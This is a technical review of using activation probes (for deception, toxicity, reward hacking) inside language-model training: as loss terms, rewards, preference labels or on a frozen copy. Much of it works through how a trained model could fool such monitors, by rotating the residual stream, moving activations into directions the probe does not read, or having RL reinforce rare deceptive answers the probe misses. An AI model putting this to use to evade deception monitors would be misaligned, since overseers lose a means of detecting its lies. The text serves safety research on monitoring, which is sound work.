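Papadatos and Freedman used this combined score to select the best of up to 32 answers, which reduced sycophancy. They did not train the language model on it. When the probe term is a loss, its influence depends on its gradient rather than its spread. A similar rule would therefore scale the combined probe gradient to 0.75 times the average length of the task gradient. If the task gradient has an average length of 2 and the combined probe gradient has a length of 5, then $\lambda = 0.75 \times 2/5 = 0.3$. Both rules set $\lambda$ from measurements made before training, and the ratio can change as the probe losses fall.

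A larger $\lambda$ does not always have a larger effect. Wehner and Fritz tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 with ten probes. Averaging the probes' outputs gave toxic reply rates of 36%, 42%, 39% and 38%, compared with 40% without the penalty. Using one probe at a time in rotation gave 37%, 36%, 32% and 34%. Each rate comes from 100 prompts and a single training run, so differences of a few points could easily be noise. The effect may be weak because the gradient of their probability penalty shrinks at low scores, so a high $\lambda$ may only get the scores there faster.

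### The last token of the prompt and of the answer

The last token is convenient because every text has exactly one, and its activation draws on the whole text. But that activation has to hold everything in a single vector, which the model also uses to predict the next token. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes earlier context as "compressed and filtered" by the time it reaches any one position, so combining positions can recover information that no single position holds.

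"Last token" can also mean either the last token of the prompt or the last token of the answer. At the end of the prompt, the model has read the request but written nothing. A toxicity probe there may detect that the user was rude, and a target of 0 would then train the model not to represent the user's rudeness, even if its reply would have been polite. At the end of the answer, the activations can reflect what the model wrote, so this is the natural position for judging an answer. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) places its deception probe there, at the middle layer, using the last token that isn't padding (filler added to make the texts in a batch equally long).

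The model uses the activation at the end of the prompt to choose the first word of its answer, and later tokens can attend to it. The activation at the end of the answer comes too late to influence any word of that answer, so a probe loss there can change future answers only by changing weights that the model also uses at other positions.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, measured how much the token position matters. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model that reasons in text before it answers. Its task was Countdown, a puzzle in which it must combine three or four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They fitted probes at layer 16 to predict whether the next answer would be correct, both before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

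| Token position | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Confidence words, such as "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
| Neutral tokens in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

A probe on the same model and layer can therefore be nearly perfect or nearly useless, depending on the token. Timing may explain part of the difference. The neutral tokens come from random points in the reasoning, and at many of them the model may not have found its equation yet. Training also improved the probe only at the end of the reasoning.

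Probes fitted at different positions also pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 or less. A developer who fits a probe at one position and applies the loss at another may push activations along a direction that has little to do with the concept there. A probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor training signal. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the end-of-reasoning probe as the reward, accuracy collapsed.

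### Mean, maximum and attention pooling

Pooling combines information from many tokens. Mean pooling applies the probe to the average activation, which for a linear probe gives the same result as averaging the token scores. Maximum pooling usually takes the highest token score, though some researchers take the maximum of each activation entry instead. An attention probe learns a second vector that gives each token a weight, then computes a weighted average.

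Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, and the probe gives the one toxic token a score of 8 and every other token −1. The mean is about −0.96, so the probe misses the toxic word. The maximum is 8. If an attention probe gives the toxic token 38% of its weight, the score is about 2.4. Using only the last token gives −1 unless that token is the toxic one.

Pooling also determines which activations the probe loss acts on. With mean pooling, each of the 200 tokens receives one two-hundredth of the gradient. With maximum pooling, only the highest-scoring token receives any gradient, until its score drops below the next highest. With an attention probe, training can lower the important token's score, or it can leave that score unchanged and alter the activations so that the probe gives the token less weight.

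Mean pooling can weaken a signal considerably in long texts. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares pairs of texts that are identical except for a final "Yes" or "No". Their activations differ only at the last token, so mean pooling divides that difference by the number of tokens. The typical text had 17 to 20 tokens in one dataset and about 195 in another, so the same difference would be about ten times smaller after pooling in the second.

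The best pooling method depends on which tokens carry the evidence. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, and McKenzie and colleagues found that attention probes and mean pooling detected this well, while last-token probes were consistently poor. Bajwa and Poesio found the same on real conversations, with AUROCs of 0.774 for mean pooling, 0.755 for an attention probe and at most 0.687 for the last token. Their sycophancy replies, however, followed a template in which only the last few words showed whether the model had given in to the user. On new questions of this kind, a last-token probe did best, at 0.879, and mean pooling did worst.

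Broader comparisons show small average differences between pooling rules. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 rules on 17 concepts in three models, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The average AUROC was 0.780 for hierarchical pooling, which ranked first, 0.770 for mean pooling, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. The differences were larger on concepts of medium difficulty, where hierarchical pooling beat the last token by 0.04 to 0.11. The overall averages are closer because some concepts were easy for nearly every rule and others were close to guessing for all of them.

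Other results are less consistent. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) scores texts on environmental, social and governance topics. The last token did best on the environmental task, and maximum pooling did best on the other two. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention probes did worse than mean pooling. Balancing the two classes in the training data helped the attention probes substantially but didn't close the gap, which suggests that a learned pooling rule needs many examples of the rarer class.

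Differences between pooling methods become very large on long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. Mean pooling missed 99% of the long attack prompts and an attention probe missed 88%. Replacing the attention probe's weighted average with a maximum reduced the misses to zero, but the probe then flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, they took attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and used the highest. This missed 3% of the attack prompts and flagged 1.2% of the ordinary ones. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, but training cost 22 times as much.

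All of these comparisons measure how well a probe reads a fixed model. For short answers whose evidence comes at the end, the last token is a sensible place to apply a training loss, though this concentrates the gradient on one position. For longer answers, mean pooling or windows seem safer, because a last-token loss would depend little on a toxic sentence in the middle.

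## Putting the probe in the loss, in the reward or in the data labels

A probe loss sends a gradient through the probe and back into the model. A developer can instead use the probe's score as a plain number to decide which answers training should make more likely. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, lists these as separate methods because a gradient through the probe gives training a strong signal about how to break the probe. Nanda doesn't know how much harder a probe is to break without that gradient, which depends partly on how much information about the probe reaches the model's weights.

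### Four uses of the same probe

| Use of the probe | What reaches the model's weights |
|---|---|
| Loss term | A direction in which to move each activation that the probe reads |
| Reward | One number for each sampled answer |
| Preference labels | Which of two answers scored better, but not by how much |
| Selection among samples | Nothing, unless the developer then trains on the selected answers |

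A loss term gives the most detailed signal, because the gradient on an activation has as many entries as the activation. It also works on texts the model didn't write. Wehner and Fritz suggest using it to train on unfiltered social media posts, so that the model learns the information in them without becoming more toxic.

A reward reduces all of this to one number per answer. If a 200-token answer gets a low reward, that number does not show which token was responsible or how its activation should have differed.

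Preference labels carry even less information. Wehner and Fritz sampled five replies to each of 10,000 prompts from the base model and scored them with a toxicity probe. The reply with the lowest toxicity probability became the chosen answer $y^+$, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer $y^-$. For each pair, DPO then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

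where $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the base model's probability. The probe does not appear in this formula. At the start of training both logarithms are zero, so with the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Wehner and Fritz used, every pair pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.05. A pair with toxicity probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 counts exactly as much as a pair with 0.49 and 0.51.

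Wehner and Fritz scored all the replies with the probe before training began. The model could still learn from the probe's labelling mistakes, but it could not be rewarded during training for producing new wording that the probe failed to flag.

Selection needs no training. The developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the best probe score, as Papadatos and Freedman did with up to 32 answers. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) also used their probes this way in *Features as Rewards*, where they trained a model to fix its own hallucinations. They sampled several responses to a suspect claim, took a majority vote on whether to retract or correct it, and kept the highest-scoring response that took the winning action.

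The model cannot adapt to a probe used only to select answers, but selection can still exploit the probe's errors. If 1% of sampled answers are bad but score unusually well, a batch of 32 has a 28% chance of containing at least one. Fine-tuning the model on the selected answers then teaches it those errors too.

### The text term and the probe term

The difference between a loss term and a reward follows from the product rule. Let $r(y)$ be the task reward for an answer $y$, and let $p(y,\theta)$ be the probability, according to the probe, that the answer is deceptive. The probe reads the model being trained, so $p$ depends on the weights $\theta$ as well as on the text. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the total reward is $R(y,\theta)=r(y)-\lambda\,p(y,\theta)$, and its average over the answers the model writes is

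$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y,\theta).$$

Both factors contain $\theta$, so the gradient has two terms. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)=\pi_\theta(y)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, each can be written as an average over sampled answers:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,\theta)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, p(y,\theta)\big].$$

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) derives the general version of this formula. The text term, which is the average containing $\log\pi_\theta$, makes high-reward answers more likely. The probe term, which is the average containing $\nabla_\theta\,p$, changes the model's activations so that the probe assigns the same answers a lower probability.

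Training on a probe loss uses only the probe term, because backpropagation stops at the text. Policy-gradient training, the standard form of reinforcement learning for language models, uses only the text term, because the software computes the reward after the model has written its answer and stores it as a constant. These methods usually turn the reward into an advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than a baseline such as the average. The course notes in the RLHF Book's *Q&A 2* describe the advantage as a detached scalar, a number that scales the gradient but has no gradient of its own.

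For a fixed output, most rewards don't depend on the model's weights, so detaching the reward omits nothing from the gradient of the expected reward. For example, whether a program passes its tests depends only on its text. A probe on the model being trained is an exception, because its score also depends on the weights. If the probe is detached, training follows only part of the gradient.

Suppose a model samples four answers to a coding request, $\lambda$ is 1, and the baseline is the average total reward of 0.45.

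| Answer | Task reward | Probe probability | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.55 |
| Deceptive, flagged by the probe | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| Deceptive, missed by the probe | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The text term makes the flagged answer rarer, but does not train the model to represent that answer differently if it writes it again. It also reinforces the missed deceptive answer as strongly as the honest, correct one. The probe term would not distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, because a probability penalty pushes a score of 0.1 down as hard as a score of 0.9.

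Schulman and colleagues list two differences between the terms. The text term requires only the reward's value, so a developer could use a yes-or-no verdict from the probe, even though such a verdict has no useful gradient. But the text term also tends to be noisier, which is one reason to subtract a baseline. They show that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if it does not depend on the choice being reinforced. Yeung and Ramaswamy tried their correctness probe as a baseline. In principle, a probe used this way can reduce the noise without changing which answers the training favours, if it reads only tokens written before the ones being reinforced.

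*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a post from July 2026, uses the missing probe term to defend some training on probes, and credits the proof to *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues. According to the post, a detached probe creates only indirect pressure, by making answers that trigger it less likely, and doesn't directly push the model to write the same answer with different activations. A footnote limits the proof to policy-gradient methods with scalar rewards. Some reinforcement learning methods differentiate through the reward, which could bring the probe term back. Schulman and colleagues give the example of deterministic policy gradients.

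### Rotating the residual stream

The rotation that Elhage and colleagues described can change a model's activations without changing its text. Suppose an activation is (2, 1), and a later layer multiplies it by weights (1, 1) and sums the results, getting 2 + 1 = 3. A frozen deception probe with weights (1, 0) and no offset gives the activation a score of 2, or a 0.88 probability of deception. If the activation and the later layer's weights are both rotated by a quarter turn, to (−1, 2) and (−1, 1), the layer still gets 1 + 2 = 3, so the model's output is the same. But the probe's weights are still (1, 0), so its score falls to −1 and its probability to 0.27, and it classifies the answer as honest.

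Each tiny step of this rotation changes the probe's output but not the probability of any text. The probe term therefore has a component along the rotation's path, but the text term does not, so training with a detached probe does not push the model along it.

*ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, explains that a full rotation of the activations leaves the computation exactly the same only if the embeddings, every layer and the output head all share it. Gradient descent through a probe is unlikely to find such a rotation when much smaller shifts in the activations can also lower the probe's score.

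Normalisation restricts which changes of basis leave the model's output unchanged. Without it, any invertible matrix would work, as long as the layers reading the stream applied its inverse. But many models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries before a layer reads it. *La RoSA* (2025) explains that a rotation still works because it preserves the activation's length, so the model divides by the same number as before. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) makes the same restriction in a formal argument, replacing general invertible matrices with orthogonal ones, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

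With RMSNorm, the later layer in the example would get 1.90 both before and after the rotation. Suppose instead that the first entry of the activation became ten times larger, giving (20, 1), and the matching weight ten times smaller, giving (0.1, 1). Without normalisation, the layer would still get 3. With RMSNorm, it would get 0.21, so the model's output would probably change.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each entry by a learned scale, which would interfere with the rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) avoids this by first merging the scales into the neighbouring weight matrices. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also complicates the rotation because it subtracts the average of the entries, which treats the direction in which all entries are equal differently from every other direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the compression method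 SliceGPT avoids this problem by rewriting the network in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

None of this weakens the main argument, which needs only one set of weight changes that change the probe's score without changing the text. A more serious limit is that most weight changes affect both the score and the text. An update that makes one answer more likely also changes the activations on other answers, and may lower their probe scores. The July post acknowledges this possible side effect.

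### Rare escapes

Critics objected in 2026 that detaching the probe only slows the same failure. Reinforcement learning is designed to optimise quantities that have no usable gradient. If the model samples a deceptive answer that the probe misses, the reward makes that answer more likely, whatever the reason it was missed. The text and the activations also come from the same weights, and each token the model writes affects later activations. A model could therefore learn to use wording that produces activations that the probe misclassifies.

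On this view, an excellent probe offers little protection over a long training run. Even if only one answer in 10,000 were both deceptive and missed by the probe, reinforcement learning could make such answers more common, because it can bring out abilities that the starting model would almost never show in 10,000 attempts. Slower training could make things worse because it also weakens the pressure against lying, giving the model longer to explore before it stops lying.

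Defenders of detached probes reply that the two methods fail in different ways. A gradient through the probe changes the activations for a given answer. A detached probe rewards answers that don't trigger it, so evasion has to start with a change in what the model writes, which people or other classifiers can inspect. The rotation example supports this reply, because a gradient through the probe encourages the rotation and a detached probe doesn't.

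*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, argues that gradient descent through a probe would shift the activations slightly, because that is easier and much faster than changing a complex behaviour. Reinforcement learning instead selects from the variation that already exists, so it would mostly reinforce real improvements. For example, if a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), nearly all of the other 16 will be free of it.

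This argument is convincing for the early part of training, but it doesn't settle what happens later. That depends on how much more reward an escape earns than an honest answer. Suppose each text has a fixed reward and training includes a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. The best trade-off between the two gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

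Suppose the reference model is honest in half of its answers and deceptive in the other half, and one in 10,000 of all its answers is deceptive but escapes the probe. If these escapes earn the same reward as honest answers, they remain 5,000 times rarer than honest answers at the optimum. If escapes instead earn 1.0, honest answers 0.8 and flagged answers 0, escapes rise to about 0.15% of all answers with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and to 81% with a $\beta$ of 0.02.

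So the objection is strong when deception earns more reward than honest work and the KL penalty is weak. If honest answers can earn just as much, a rare escape has no advantage. The model may also never sample the escapes. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* found that hacks in a small arithmetic task were often lazy and obvious. Cleverer ones almost never appeared, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen them. This is weak evidence about long training on harder tasks, which is the case that concerns the critics.

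Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, takes a position between the two sides and thinks a reward based on internal signals could work in a system that stores beliefs and desires separately, as Byrnes believes the brain does. The probe would read the beliefs and the reward would update only the desires, so training would not directly undermine the probe.

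Byrnes later conceded part of the objection in a correction. If such a system happened to deceive without triggering the probe, the reward would make it do so more often, and a partly successful attempt could improve step by step. The reward would still not directly create a plan to evade the probe where none existed. Language models don't have this separation, and Byrnes considers the straightforward version of the method "almost definitely a very bad idea" for them.

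Detaching the probe may not make its failure any less serious. A commenter on Nanda's post guesses that reinforcement learning will be worse for monitoring, because a gradient through one probe will probably break only that probe, while an evasion learned from rewards may also work on others. This is plausible because the gradient follows one probe's weights, whereas wording that makes deception look honest changes the input to every probe. A developer who relies on held-out probes might then find the detached probe's slower failure harder to detect.

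### Reading the text with a frozen copy

A developer can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, usually one saved before training. The model being trained writes an answer, the copy processes the same text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Prasad and colleagues did this with attention probes on their base model. The probe's output depends only on the text, so $\nabla_\theta\,p$ is zero and the text term is the whole gradient of the expected reward.

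Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* explains that the gradient cannot flow through the probes because they run on a frozen copy of the model. The model being trained therefore learns to write tokens that score well instead of producing activations that fool the probes. Detaching the probes would have been enough to block the gradient, but the frozen copy also keeps the score of a given text the same throughout training.

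With a detached probe on the current model, one update can lower the score of some deceptive text as a side effect, and later updates can then reinforce that text. Scoring the text with a frozen copy of the model prevents this. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to generate tasks, also uses a frozen reference model, so that the reward depends on the task and not on the changing hidden states of the model that wrote it.

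The model can still game the probe through its text, by learning wording that the probe on the frozen copy scores too highly. Another comment on Nanda's post points out that a reward model with a linear output is basically a probe on the final residual stream. The frozen-copy method resembles a reward model very closely, since a separate network reads a finished answer and a linear layer turns its activations into a score, so it has the same basic weakness. Prasad and colleagues multiplied the probe's score by ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic, so that a high probe score alone could not produce a high reward.

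In the comments on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, its author ranks probing a frozen copy of the model above using a detached probe on the current model, and both above passing a gradient through the probe. This seems right if the main worry is representation shift. But a frozen copy removes some of the reason for using a probe, because its activations show how the old model represents the text, not what the trained model represented while writing it. If the trained model learned a new fact during training and then lied about it plausibly, the copy's activations might not show that the statement was false. A frozen copy therefore seems better suited to detecting toxicity, which is visible in the text, than lies about facts the copy never learned.

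The copy must also process every sampled answer, which adds to the compute needed for training. A fixed probe can also stop being informative as the model's answers change. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* found that a probe can classify held-out examples well yet give nearly the same reward to everything the current model writes. If four answers score 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98, their advantages are only 0.005 above or below zero. Some algorithms divide advantages by their spread, which would make these differences large enough to train on but would enlarge any noise in the probe's scores by the same factor.

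## Why a frozen probe can be satisfied without the change it stands for

A model can reach a very low loss on a frozen probe and still behave as before. The argument for this has four premises. First, a probe measures only one direction in an activation space with thousands of dimensions. Second, models often encode a concept in several directions, or alongside features that usually occur with it. Third, training lowers the loss through whatever change is easiest. Fourth, a frozen probe can't adapt when the activations change. If all four hold, a low probe loss does not show that the unwanted behaviour has gone. Each premise faces a serious objection, and the objection to the third matters most in practice.

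### An example with two entries

Suppose toxic inputs give a model the activation (2, 2) and harmless inputs give it (−2, −2). The model's reply depends on the sum of the two entries, and is toxic when the sum is 4 and harmless when it is −4. A frozen probe has weights (1, 0), so its score is the first entry. It scores toxic inputs 2 and harmless inputs −2, which separates the two classes perfectly. With a target of 0, the probe loss on the toxic input is 2.13.

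Suppose training moves the toxic activation to (−2, 6). The sum is still 4, so the model writes the same toxic reply, and a KL penalty would be zero because the output probabilities haven't changed. But the probe score is now −2, the same as for a harmless input, and the loss has dropped to 0.13. The frozen probe can no longer separate the classes, though a newly trained probe could easily do so using the second entry, which is 6 for toxic inputs and −2 for harmless ones.

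The developer wanted training to move the toxic activation to (−2, −2), where the output would be harmless. That point has the same probe loss as (−2, 6), and both are about 5.7 from the starting point.

### One direction among thousands

This kind of evasion is possible whenever the output depends on $u\cdot h$, the probe depends on $w\cdot h$, and $u$ and $w$ do not lie along the same line. Some change $\delta$ to the activation then has $u\cdot\delta=0$ and $w\cdot\delta<0$, so it lowers the probe score without changing the output. In the example, $\delta$ is (−4, 4). In an activation with 4,096 entries, 4,095 independent directions have no effect on the probe score.

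A probe can also read a concept perfectly from a small part of what the model stores about it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish the vector $a$ that a feature adds to the activation from the vector $b$ that a probe uses to read it. Accurate reading requires $b\cdot a\approx 1$ and $b$ nearly perpendicular to the vectors that other features add, but $a$ and $b$ can themselves be almost perpendicular. If $a$ is (1, 10) and $b$ is (1, 0), the probe reads the feature exactly, although their cosine similarity is 0.10. Training could set the first entry of $a$ to zero, the only part the probe reads, and leave more than 99% of the vector's length.

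Garg and colleagues also show that bounding the lengths of these vectors limits the mismatch. Since $b\cdot a=1$, the cosine similarity is one divided by the product of the two lengths, so it is at least 0.25 if neither vector is longer than 2. This rules out the extreme cases, but at a cosine similarity of 0.25, the part of the feature perpendicular to the probe's direction still has 97% of the feature's length.

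A stronger objection is that many more components use the activation in a real model than in the example. Every later layer takes its input from the residual stream, so a change that doesn't affect one layer may affect another and make the text worse. If the probe reads the same direction that later layers use for the behaviour, lowering the probe's score also changes what those layers do, unless their weights change too. A developer can check for this by editing the activation along the probe's direction and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

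A direction that looks responsible for an error can fail this check. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a 160-million-parameter model at a stage of training when it did worse than chance on a forced-choice test involving repeated names. A linear direction encoded whether a name had already appeared, so it was a plausible cause of the errors. If it had caused them, removing it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 0.317 to 0.290, and subtracting four times as much of the direction lowered it to 0.230. The direction had some effect on the model's answers, but it would have been the wrong target to train against.

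### Redundant encodings and correlates

A model can hold several versions of what people call one concept. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that are too vague. The directions were distinct, and removing some left other refusal components in place. Yet steering the model along any of them had much the same effect, which suggests a shared core. A probe that captured this core would be harder to evade than the differences between the directions alone imply.

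Probes also pick up features that are only correlated with the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. Their proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

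Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes toxicity and the second encodes profanity. The examples nearest the boundary are a toxic one at (1, 0.5) and a harmless one at (−1, −0.5). A probe that uses only the first entry has a margin of 1. Aligning its weights with (1, 0.5) raises the margin to 1.12, so fitting favours a probe that relies partly on profanity. With weights of length 1, this probe gives the toxic example a score of 1.12. Lowering the profanity entry from 0.5 to −2 would bring the score to zero without changing the toxicity entry. A model trained against this probe could therefore learn to write insults without profanity instead of becoming less toxic.

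The evidence for redundancy is weaker than it first looks, though. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes pointed in very different directions, but each had only 500 training examples for an activation with more than a thousand entries, so some of the difference between them is probably noise from fitting. A second objection is that, for a concept with two classes, removing a single direction is enough to defeat every linear predictor, in the precise sense defined in work on exact erasure.

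### What exact linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, a method that edits activations so that linear predictors can't detect a chosen concept. It relies on the fact that, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

One half of the proof assumes that the class means are equal. A linear predictor's average output is then the same for every class. By Jensen's inequality, if the loss is convex, the average loss on a class is at least the loss at the average output. So the predictor can do no better than one that ignores the activation and always outputs that average.

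The edit itself is

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\,(x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean activation. The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions that correlate with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Among all edits of this form that meet the guarantee, this one changes the activations least on average. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, it removes at most one direction in the rescaled space when the concept has two classes.

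Training against one frozen probe doesn't have the same effect as exact erasure because it constrains the difference between the toxic and harmless means in only one direction. In the two-entry example, this difference starts at (4, 4), and evasion changes it to (0, 8). The frozen probe registers only the first entry, while exact erasure requires both to be zero. For an activation with 4,096 entries, erasure imposes 4,096 conditions, of which the probe tests the equivalent of one. Many different probes can read the same concept because any probe that isn't perpendicular to the difference between the means picks up some of it. The premise about redundancy holds in this sense, even if the model stores nothing twice.

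Repeatedly deleting the directions that fitted probes use, as Elazar and colleagues did, is much less efficient than equalising the means. In a test on the language model BERT with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions, and classifiers could still do better than always guessing the most common class. *LEACE* removed 17 dimensions and met its guarantee.

In another test, the researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The average gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. Equal means for men and women overall do not guarantee equal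 means within each profession, so a linear classifier may still treat the two groups differently.

After erasure, a nonlinear classifier can recover much more than a linear one. Suppose one entry of the erased representation is 3 or −3 for toxic inputs and 1 or −1 for harmless ones, with each sign equally likely. Both classes have a mean of zero, but a classifier that uses the absolute value separates them perfectly. A transformer's layers contain nonlinear steps, so the model could keep using a concept that no linear probe can fit. *LEACE* leaves open whether gradient descent would learn such an encoding if developers applied erasure during training. *LEACE* also conjectures that no method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated.

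Even linear scores can remain informative by other measures, such as AUROC. If four toxic inputs score 1, 1, 1 and −3 and every harmless input scores 0, both groups have the same mean score, but the AUROC is 0.75. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes this gap, which exists because AUROC depends on the order of the scores and is not a convex loss. A developer who checks erasure with AUROC could therefore find a signal in activations that meet the guarantee exactly.

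### The easiest change

Gradient descent makes whichever weight changes lower the loss most, whether or not they are what the developer intended. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning suggest that these changes are often shallow. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal transformation on top, which the paper calls a wrapper. The wrapper made a capability look as if it had changed, but a few gradient steps on a related task brought it back.

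Preference training against toxicity gave a similar result in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. According to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the trained model wrote less toxic text, yet all its parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values, and it still contained the weight vectors that promote toxic words. The paper attributed the improvement mainly to weaker activation of the neurons that use those vectors. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) later tested this explanation by setting those neurons in the original models to their post-training activations. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the improvement, depending on the model, so most of it came from other changes.

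These results support the premise that training makes small changes, but they also weaken the argument against probe losses. A small change to GPT-2's weights was enough to make its text less toxic. Genuine changes in behaviour can also be small, so the premise alone doesn't show that a model will learn to evade the probe instead.

The main objection to the whole argument comes from Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. If evading the probe is the only way for a model to do well on its task, the probe has to be very robust. But the training data often allow both an intended and an unintended solution, and the model can do well with either. The probe then only needs to be harder to evade than the intended solution is to learn, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar". Nanda reports that this approach seemed to work somewhat in earlier research on fine-tuning.

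Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a well-known version of this objection in 2022. He argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* accepts this but adds that the two effects may grow at very different rates. If nine tenths of the optimisation pressure went into making thoughts more aligned, the method might be worth using.

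The two-entry example shows what could determine the balance. The gradient of the probe loss acts only on the first entry, so by itself it would move the toxic activation to (−2, 2), not (−2, 6). The output would fall from 4 to 0, halfway to harmless. Whether the second entry then moves depends on the rest of the objective:

| What the rest of the objective favours | Toxic activation after training | Output | Probe score |
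|---|---|---|---|
| The original toxic reply | (−2, 6) | 4 | −2 |
| Neither reply | (−2, 2) | 0 | −2 |
| A harmless reply | (−2, −2) | −4 | −2 |

Evasion is therefore most likely when another loss term rewards the behaviour that the probe penalises. Wehner and Fritz created this conflict by fine-tuning on toxic comments. A KL penalty on toxic prompts would have a similar effect, since it penalises the model for departing from its old answers. Libon and colleagues avoided this by applying their KL penalty only to harmless requests.

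The intended change is easiest when the task loss already favours a harmless reply, but then the developer may not need the probe. The task loss alone would lower both entries from 2 to −2, and the probe score would fall with them. A probe loss could help most where raters can't check the answers, but there the task loss may reward confident falsehoods, which makes the model more likely to learn the evasive solution. I think that the objection is right in principle, and that how much it matters in a given case depends on how strongly the rest of the objective rewards the bad behaviour.

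In the comments on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a reader suggests that a detector could be robust because the model may need the representation for many other tasks, so scrambling it would hurt performance. Byrnes replies that the model can keep an accurate representation in a form that the detector can't read. The toy model does this, since it still distinguishes toxic from harmless inputs and only the first entry has lost the information. Models trained expressly to evade probes have learned to do so, but this does not show how often ordinary training would find the same solutions.

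### A probe that cannot adapt

In the two-entry example, refitting the probe after the shift would move its weight to the second entry, so the toxic input would have a high loss again. If the probe is frozen, a single shift is enough to keep the loss low permanently.

A frozen probe can stay accurate during fine-tuning if nothing pushes the activations away from it. After Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned a model on toxic comments without any probe penalty, probes fitted before the training still had an AUROC of about 0.96. Nanda worries less about frozen probes than about regularly refitted ones, because training against refitted probes could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. A developer who uses a frozen probe can probably fit another one afterwards. A commenter on Nanda's post argues that if a model has so far evaded probes only by shifting to another linear encoding, it would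 probably keep doing so, and refitting would keep working. Nanda replies that each refit adds pressure against being readable at all.

An older experiment shows that letting the probe adapt during training does not guarantee success. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks to classify tweets, for example by sentiment. They wanted the networks' representations to contain no information about the author's race, gender or age. During training, a second classifier, the adversary, learned to predict the attribute from the representation. The network received the adversary's gradient with its sign reversed, so it learned to make the adversary fail. The adversary kept learning throughout, which makes this a harder test than a frozen probe.

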